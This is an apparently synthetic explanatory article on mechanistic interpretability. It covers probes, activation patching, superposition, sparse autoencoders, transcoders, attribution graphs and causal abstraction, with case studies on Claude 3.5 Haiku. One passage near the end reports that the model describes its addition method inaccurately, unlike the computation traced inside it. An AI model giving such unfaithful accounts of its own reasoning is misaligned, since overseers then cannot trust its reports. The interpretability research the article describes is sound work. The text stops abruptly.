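# What mechanistic interpretability can explain about large generative models

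## How generative models work and what there is to explain about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible and showing how they interact. Much of the work concerns generative models, which are trained to produce new samples, such as text or images, that resemble the training data. The two families that matter most here are large language models, which write text one piece at a time, and diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise over many steps.

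Mechanistic interpretability exists because developers train neural networks rather than writing their mechanisms by hand. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each stage takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next stage. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, millions of times, in whatever direction lowers the error on some measurable task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only this process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can print every number the network computes, but that does not explain what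 the numbers are for.

### Language models and the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. By the chain rule of probability, this is enough to give a probability to an entire text:

$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$

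Training raises the probability the model gives to the texts in its training data. To write something new, a program draws one token from the model's predicted distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The usual network for this job is the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it in the way most interpretability researchers now do. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and no layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At one position in the text, layer $l$ does this:

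$h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$

Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at every position.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head compares the current position with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. One set of learned matrices determines which positions a head draws from, and another determines what it copies. No head can draw from a later position, so only the last position has access to the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from there.

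The feed-forward part processes each position separately and contains the neurons. Each neuron acts as a small rule that adds an output vector to the residual stream when an input pattern is present. Both the pattern and the vector are learned. The neuron's activation depends on how well the stream matches the pattern, and the layer multiplies the vector by this activation before adding it to the stream.

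After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one learned vector per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, and the last step is linear apart from a rescaling, a researcher can split any token's score into contributions from each head, each feed-forward part and the original token vector. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, a researcher can calculate how much of the score for "Paris" came directly from a particular head in layer 20. This method covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may matter mainly because it changes the input to later layers, and most of the difficulty lies in tracing these indirect effects.

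### Diffusion models and the removal of noise

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw random noise $e$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e$

The index $t$ marks how far the noising has gone. Early on, $a_t$ is close to one and $s_t$ is close to zero. By the end, $a_t$ is close to zero, $s_t$ is close to one, and only noise remains. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses a version in which the squares of the two coefficients sum to one. For example, when $a_t = 0.8$, $s_t$ is $0.6$ and the image still makes up the larger share. When $a_t = 0.1$, $s_t$ is about $0.995$ and hardly any of the image is left.

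The network at the centre of the model is the denoiser. It receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise $e$, and training lowers the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that was really there. Since $x_t$ is known, an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image:

$\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - s_t \hat{e}) / a_t$

Some developers train the denoiser to output the clean image, a "velocity" or a "score" instead of the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that simple algebra converts the ideal version of any of these four quantities into the others, though the choice affects how stable training and sampling are.

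One pass through the denoiser is rarely enough. When the noise is heavy, many clean images could have produced the noisy input, and the guess with the least squared error is an average of them, which looks blurry. Generation therefore starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, each time using its estimate to move to a slightly lower noise level. Each application is called a denoising step. Peebles and Xie used 250 steps to make the images for their main comparisons, while Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran FLUX.1 schnell, a fast image generator, with four. Coarse structure tends to appear before detail. The weights are the same at every step; only the noisy input and the value of $t$ change.

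In many models, a separate network first compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion model works on this latent instead of on pixels, and a decoder then turns the finished latent back into a picture. In Peebles and Xie's system, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes 196,608 numbers, becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers per cell, or 4,096 numbers in total.

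So far the model makes images of nothing in particular. For text conditioning, a text encoder (another trained network) turns the prompt into vectors, and the denoiser receives these as an additional input. This alone tends to follow the prompt rather loosely, so developers usually add guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the common form. During training they deleted the condition (in their case a class label such as a breed of dog) at random from some of the examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. During generation they ran the network both ways at each step and exaggerated the difference:

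$\hat{e} = \hat{e}_{\text{without}} + g \, (\hat{e}_{\text{with}} - \hat{e}_{\text{without}})$

With $g = 1$ this is ordinary conditional sampling. Larger values give images that fit the condition better and look cleaner but vary less. Guidance slightly complicates explaining the output, because a guided step combines two runs of the network and neither run alone accounts for the step.

Denoisers commonly use one of two architectures, the U-Net or the transformer. The U-Net, the older of the two, is built from convolutions, which combine each point of the image with its near neighbours. It shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, hence the U. According to *oboro* (2025), mainstream image models up to about 2023, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, used modified U-Nets with some attention added. Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer and got better images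 by their main measure. According to *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng et al., 2026), more recent work has largely moved to such diffusion transformers.

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Patches two cells wide turn the 32 by 32 grid into 256 tokens. As in a language model, each position has a residual stream that the attention and feed-forward parts add to. But image patches have no "earlier" or "later", so every patch can read from every other, and the model outputs an estimate of the noise at each patch rather than a list of token probabilities. The noise level adjusts the scale of the activations in each layer. In FLUX.1, text and image tokens first pass through 19 blocks that use separate weights for each and connect them only through a shared attention operation. They then pass through 38 blocks that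 process them together.

### Features, circuits, interventions and emergent structure

A single activation seldom means much by itself, so researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one property of the input or output, such as "this text is in French" or "this patch is red". Often the pattern is a direction. If we picture the 4,096 numbers of a residual stream as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, how far the arrow extends along a certain direction may track how red the patch will be. A feature often doesn't correspond to a single neuron, since a neuron tends to respond to several things that look unrelated. Authors use the word "feature" somewhat differently. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for properties of the input that a human can interpret, which leaves open what to call a direction that affects the network's output but that humans can't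 interpret.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a very small circuit, the feature for the words *stop sign* might raise the activation of the feature for red.

Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is real with interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal activation or component and see what happens to the output. Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a chosen number. A number between zero and one weakens the feature, a number above one strengthens it, and a negative number reverses its effect. A feature that is active whenever the picture contains red might cause the red, or it might be a by-product that nothing downstream uses, and observation alone can't show which. If weakening the feature makes the red go away, it probably isn't just a by-product.

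People design some of a network's organisation, such as the number of layers, the residual stream or the U-shape of a U-Net. Researchers in this area call the rest emergent, meaning that nobody designed it and the training objective does not specify it. A language model's objective is defined in terms of tokens and a denoiser's in terms of noise, with no term in either for grammar, cats or the colour red. If a trained denoiser has a direction for red, that direction developed because it helped to lower the error.

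A well-known example, which Sharkey and colleagues cite, is a small transformer that researchers trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2). The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, whereas a person would add and then subtract twelve. The researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Which parts of a model are designed and which emerge in training also depends on the architecture. The convolutions in a U-Net build in the assumption that neighbouring points are related. A diffusion transformer receives a code for each patch's position but has to learn how to use those codes during training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) slightly overstates this when it says that training has to supply all the spatial structure.

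People also use "emergent" for abilities said to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. This second sense concerns how test results change with scale. A tiny network can have emergent structure in the sense used here, and a sudden jump in a large model's test results would not by itself show how the model is organised inside.

### Three questions about one red stop sign

An image generator asked for a white stop sign may draw a red one. Mazur and colleagues examined this failure in FLUX.1, and it is a useful example because the question "why is it red?" is ambiguous.

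Running the prompt many times with different starting noise and counting the red signs shows how often this happens. The result is a performance score, a number that rates the outputs without reference to how the model produced them. A user choosing between two generators would want this score. But two models could both fail on 25 of 30 attempts, and so get the same score, for entirely different reasons.

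Another thing to explain is the mechanism inside the model that produces the red. Several mechanisms would fit the same count. The text encoder might lose the word "white", so that the denoiser never receives it. Or the word might reach the denoiser and push against red, while "stop sign" pushes harder the other way. If the two signals compete, weakening the link from "stop sign" to red should allow the sign to come out white. If "white" is lost, the same change might remove the red, but nothing would make the sign white in particular. Mazur and colleagues' interventions favour the explanation with two competing signals.

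The remaining question is why training gave the model this mechanism. The obvious guess is that nearly all the stop signs in its training images were red, and Mazur and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data. Their interventions can't establish this because they act on the activations of a finished network. Testing the guess would require changing the data, for instance by adding many white stop signs, then training again and checking whether the mechanism still forms. Even if the guess were confirmed, it wouldn't tell us what the mechanism is, since two networks trained on the same red signs could produce the red in different ways.

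So "because of the training images" and "because one internal signal outweighed another" can both be correct explanations of why the sign is red. They conflict only when someone claims that one makes the other unnecessary or that one is unreliable, and opinions divide roughly along these lines. Some researchers think that trained networks can be reverse-engineered, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposals. Others think that the data and the training process explain more of what a model does than an inventory of its parts ever will. Sceptics suspect that the features and circuits in published accounts may be artefacts of the methods used to find them. Still others would count an account of a network's insides as understanding if it lets people predict or control what the network does.

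## Methods for finding structure inside a trained network

Methods for reverse-engineering a network support claims of different strength. Some show only that the activations contain certain information, others show that a component affects the output, and a few suggest how one feature produces another. Researchers developed most of these methods on language models, so the examples here are mainly about text, but they have adapted several to the repeated denoising steps of diffusion models.

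### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. Suppose the question is whether a language model keeps track of which language it is processing. The researcher runs it on a few thousand English and French sentences, saves the vector $h$ from some layer each time, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

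$P(\text{French}) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$

comes out high for the French sentences and low for the English ones. (The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from zero to one.) If the probe also does well on new sentences, information that separates the two sets is present at that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that finding information in a layer with a probe doesn't explain how the model uses it to produce an output, and that the model may not use it at all. A probe for French may also have detected something else, such as sentence length, if the French examples happened to be longer. And a probe can only find a concept that somebody thought of in advance. Sharkey and colleagues treat probing as a separate approach from reverse engineering, because the researcher starts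 with a concept and looks for where the network represents it.

Finding that information is present in a network can still settle some questions. One possible explanation of the red stop sign was that the text encoder loses the word "white" before the denoiser receives it. If a probe could reliably distinguish prompts for a white sign from prompts for a red one using the encoder's output, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

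### Ablation and activation patching

Testing whether a component matters requires intervening on it. The crudest method is ablation, in which researchers replace the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for most activations. Their larger criticism is that ablation doesn't isolate the information that matters. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that it is about a location. Ablating a component may spoil the answer by removing any of this information.

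Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activation with the one that component had on a different prompt, changing only what differs between the prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a pair of landmarks to describe the standard experiment. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher saves the activations and records the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Say the difference is 4.
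2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". "Rome" now wins, and the same difference is −3.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again. When the computation reaches one chosen component, such as the feed-forward part of layer 16 at the last token of the landmark's name, the program overwrites its output with the saved one from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered stream. Say the difference comes out at 0.5.
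4. The researcher works out how much of the gap between the first two runs the swap has closed:

$\text{effect} = \dfrac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \dfrac{0.5 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = 0.5$

An effect of zero means the swap changed nothing, and an effect of one means it fully restored the clean result. Here one component carries enough of the difference between the two landmarks to close half the gap. Repeating the swap for every component shows where that difference matters. The method is still in regular use. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same formula to letter counting, with corrupted prompts that change the word, the target letter or both.

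What a swap tests depends on its direction. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, which patching researchers call "denoising" (unrelated to diffusion), tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how the two tests can disagree. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that needs both words raises the score for "Prize". Restoring only the head's output in a corrupted run has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, so the first test does not reveal the head's role. The second test does, because corrupting the head's output in a clean run ruins the answer.

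Disabling one part of a network can understate its contribution if other parts can do the same job. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", partly by using attention heads that copy the right name. When researchers disable one of these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. The final score alone would then show less than a third of the disabled head's contribution.

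Results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Earlier work added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name and located factual recall in GPT-2 XL in the early-middle feed-forward layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one. Noise had given a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from replacement, which barely stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, but they do not call the earlier peak an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper result.

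Even a well-run patching experiment can only find components that behave differently between its prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country can reveal components that handle the person, but not those that supply "the answer is a country", because they do the same thing in both runs. Patching also doesn't establish what a component computes. To work that out, researchers need parts of the network with recognisable meanings, which neurons often lack.

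### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several properties that seem unrelated. Researchers dispute how common these neurons are. Attention heads can also mix functions, so studying larger components doesn't remove the problem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

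Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen with a network small enough to understand completely. It squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature.

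Take three features and only two dimensions. If the features are equally important and all rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad C = (-0.5, -0.87)$

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. A direction's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. Setting the constant $b$ to zero gives these readings:

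| Active features | Before ReLU (A, B, C) | After ReLU (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and all three read 0.

The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 1 per cent of the cases where any is active, so the network can store the third feature with very little interference. If each is active half the time, two or more coincide in over half of those cases. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in training. With five features of unequal importance and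 two dimensions, a network whose features were always active kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.

The triangle also shows why looking at neurons one by one can mislead. If the two numbers in $h$ are the activations of two units, the first changes whenever any of the three features is active, and the second changes for both B and C. Neither unit corresponds to a single feature, even though the features are distinct. Larger networks can represent many more features in this overlapping way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

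Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the toy results apply to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which there was no shortage of dimensions, but neurons still became polysemantic because of noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity.

### Sparse autoencoders

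If features overlap in this way, the task is to work backwards from the activations to the features without knowing the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that attempts this. A researcher runs the original model on a large amount of data, saves the activation vector $h$ at one place, and trains the autoencoder to rewrite each $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give the usual form. The encoder turns the activations into feature strengths $z$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of the activations:

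$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Training minimises

$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, R(z)$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, $R(z)$, penalises using many features at once, for instance by summing the entries of $z$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction.

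When A and B are both active in the triangle, the plain readings of 0.5 and 0.5 would rebuild a vector of half the right length. The reconstruction term therefore pushes the encoder towards 1, 1, 0, which rebuilds the vector exactly. The encoder has its own weights and can learn stronger readings and thresholds, but with just three features, no encoder of this form gets every case right. For example, doubling the readings corrects the pair but gives A a reading of 2 when it is active alone. The errors are usually smaller in a space of several thousand dimensions, where most directions overlap far less.

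With a longer feature list, the autoencoder could add a separate feature for "A and B together", which rebuilds the vector perfectly with one active entry instead of two. This would lower the loss even though the data contain no such feature. So a low loss shows that the listed features can describe the activations with few active entries, but not that the network uses those features.

Researchers also have to interpret each feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and it is easy to get this wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features from a related kind of auxiliary network and at first mislabelled one as representing sums that end in 5. When they tested it on every two-digit addition problem, they found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

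### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in a network. It can show that a "stop sign" feature is active before a feed-forward layer and a "red" feature after it, but not how the layer computed the second from the first. The layer contains thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function to a mixture of features, so the effect of "stop sign" on "red" may depend on all the other active features.

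A transcoder is built almost identically, but its training target is different. It takes the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output $y$:

$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, R(z)$

The transcoder can now replace the layer. Each of its features has an input direction, which determines when it activates, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can calculate how strongly an earlier feature drives a later one at the same position in the text by taking the dot product of the earlier feature's output vector and the later feature's input direction, without tracing the effect through the original layer's neurons.

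Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} z^{k}$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains a researcher has to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained layer by layer produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The result is much easier to read, but if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" over many layers, the simplified path omits that process. A transcoder learns to imitate outputs, and its training doesn't guarantee that it computes them the same way as the layer it replaces.

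The imitation is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest version for a small 18-layer language model. It had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When they replaced all the model's feed-forward layers with it, the combined system's most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time, on a test set that excluded the easiest predictions.

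### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses transcoder features to trace how a model produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG".

They first replace each feed-forward layer with the cross-layer transcoder. The replacement isn't exact, so at every layer and position they add an error term equal to the real output minus the transcoder's output on this prompt. They then freeze attention, so that each head keeps the weights it gave to earlier positions in the original run even if the features change. They also freeze the rescaling that the model applies to its activations. They call the result a local replacement model, and its output on this prompt is exactly the same as the original model's. The error terms guarantee this match,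 so it isn't evidence for the account.

With these parts fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear, and the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from its output vectors to the target's input direction, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If the source has activation 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The target's total input, before its threshold is applied, is simply the sum of the contributions arriving from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms.

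Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It estimates how much each node (a feature, token or error term) influences the output, directly and indirectly, and removes the minor ones. With the standard settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten, and the pruned graph accounts for about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph did. A researcher then groups similar features by hand. In the acronym example, features for the word "Digital" lead to features for writing a D in the right place. These, along with similar features for "Analytics" and "Group", lead to features for writing "DAG".

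The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test its predictions on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on later groups. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features for writing "DA", as the graph predicted.

They ran similar tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, with the sum 36 + 59. In its graph, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, because the size was about right and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

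Across many features in the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of disabling the first feature. The agreement was reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers. On this evidence, the graphs are a good source of hypotheses about particular steps but do not yet accurately simulate the whole computation.

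### What the error terms and frozen attention leave out

Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so any path that reaches one stops there. Enough of the graph usually remains to follow, but in one case almost none did. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like it. This limits the method's use on unusual inputs, where an explanation might be most wanted.

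Freezing attention hides a different part of the computation. The graph shows what information each head moved, but not why the head took it from that position. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show how the model found that word. Earlier research on small transformers had already found that certain heads do this by looking for a previous occurrence of the current word and copying whatever followed it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but doesn't show how the model picked 1945.

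The interventions on the acronym prompt don't address this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen during those tests too. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In another case study, the same team found that features for familiar names switch off the features for declining to answer. To explain why a model confidently invents a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why a particular feature was inactive when it should have been active, and that feature will be one of millions of inactive ones.

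### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction to provide a precise standard for when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, which the methods above lack. Causal abstraction applies the swap used in activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention, to both the network and the proposed algorithm.

The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and a map $\pi$ that assigns each variable to some part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a direction. Then come two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the base input but sets a variable $V$ to the value it has on the source input. In the network, the researcher runs the base input but overwrites the activations $\pi(V)$ with the ones they have on the source input. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network,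 under that map, if the two outputs always agree:

$\text{Network}_{\pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{Algorithm}_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \quad \text{for all } b, s \text{ and } V$

where $V$ may also be several variables swapped together.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two first and store their sum in a certain group of neurons, or it might add the last two first and store that sum in the same neurons. Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so the network's ordinary answers can't show which one it uses. An experimenter can separate them by running the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 while setting those neurons to the values they take on a source input of 4, 5, 7. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12 if the neurons hold the sum of the first two numbers, and 1 + 12 = 13 if they hold the sum of the last two.

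Nobody can try every pair of inputs, and large networks rarely agree perfectly with a hypothesis, so researchers sample many swaps and report the share that match. An attribution graph for one prompt, tested with a handful of interventions, falls far short of the full definition of causal abstraction, though causal abstraction requires a hypothesis to start from. Ameisen and colleagues describe their replacement models as similar in spirit, but note that the older methods usually need someone to specify a task, while theirs can start from any prompt.

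### Making circuit discovery scale

Sparse features make circuits easier to interpret, but the circuits take much more computation to find. Two layers with 16,000 features each have 256 million possible links between them, far too many to patch one at a time. Researchers use gradients, which are also used in training, to estimate the effects of many patches at once, but this still requires extra passes through the model for every example.

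Attribution graphs require most of their computing at the start, to train a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take about 210 hours on one H100 (a high-end AI chip) for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Others can then reuse the trained transcoder. Anthropic has released an open-source library for making the graphs, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

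Yin and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, try to avoid interventions during the search altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many examples and records the activations. It then predicts each later component from the earlier ones with a linear regression that penalises non-zero coefficients. For features $Z_i$ at one layer and $Z_j$ at a later one, it finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

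$\lVert Z_j - A^{T} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$

where $\lVert A \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty drives most of them to exactly zero, and the links that survive form the circuit. This takes one pass through the model per example, and the result describes a whole task instead of a single prompt.

They tested the method on a benchmark of 16 small models with known circuits, and on the GPT-2 task of completing the sentence about John and Mary. They report that it recovered the links about as accurately as the best gradient-based methods, in a fraction of the running time. In theory, it is guaranteed to be faster only when prompts are long enough relative to the number of locations under study.

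Regression on recorded activations takes less computation than patching, but it only measures which features vary together. Two features that both depend on a third can look connected when neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues aim to recover a skeleton of dependencies and do not claim to measure the causal effect of each link. The natural use is to shortlist links by regression and then patch those. So far, the accuracy results cover ordinary components such as attention heads. The method was developed for circuits made of sparse features, but the evidence for those is a qualitative case study on sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a demonstration that the circuits helped a classifier cope with a new kind of data.

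## The case that large language models can be reverse-engineered

Researchers who think large language models can be reverse-engineered believe that a trained network contains parts with recognisable meanings, that these parts connect into circuits, and that with enough work people could map the whole network. Few would deny that some parts of some models fit this description. Researchers disagree about how far it extends and whether the examples worked out so far are typical.

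The view took its present form in research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, and found many neurons and connections that they could interpret. The network built detectors for circles from curves, for dog heads from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and for cars from wheels and windows. Some small circuits worked like the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. The researchers also proposed that similar features and circuits appear in different networks, so that findings about one model would apply to others.

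*Curve Detectors*, a study in the same series, argued that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to completely reverse-engineering a network. It also acknowledged that not every neuron is meaningful. *Zoom In* had described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a car detector whose feature seemed to be spread across a set of neurons that detect dogs. Researchers came to explain such cases by superposition, and many turned from studying neurons directly to using sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

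### Planning a rhyme

The best-known results for language models come from attribution graphs, which trace one output back through transcoder features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, they asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

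When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Because the model predicts one token at a time, it could have written a plausible line and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, which is what the researchers expected, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

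To test whether those features influenced the line, the researchers altered them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The words before the ending changed too, which suggests that the model picks the last word before it gets there.

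This is strong evidence about one kind of task in one model. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the method, made the broader claim on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that language models predict several tokens ahead "a lot of the time". That may well be right, but rhyming couplets are a poor test of it because the form practically requires planning.

### Adding two numbers, and the prompts that gave nothing

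Lindsey and colleagues also found that the features for the last digit of 36 + 59 became active outside arithmetic exercises, for example when the model had to work out the year of a journal article from its volume number. This suggests that the features are part of a general addition procedure that the model reuses in other tasks.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The attribution graph for the sum contains no such procedure. Even if some details of the graph are disputed, this mismatch is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer.

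A third case involved a chain of two facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model did not depend only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

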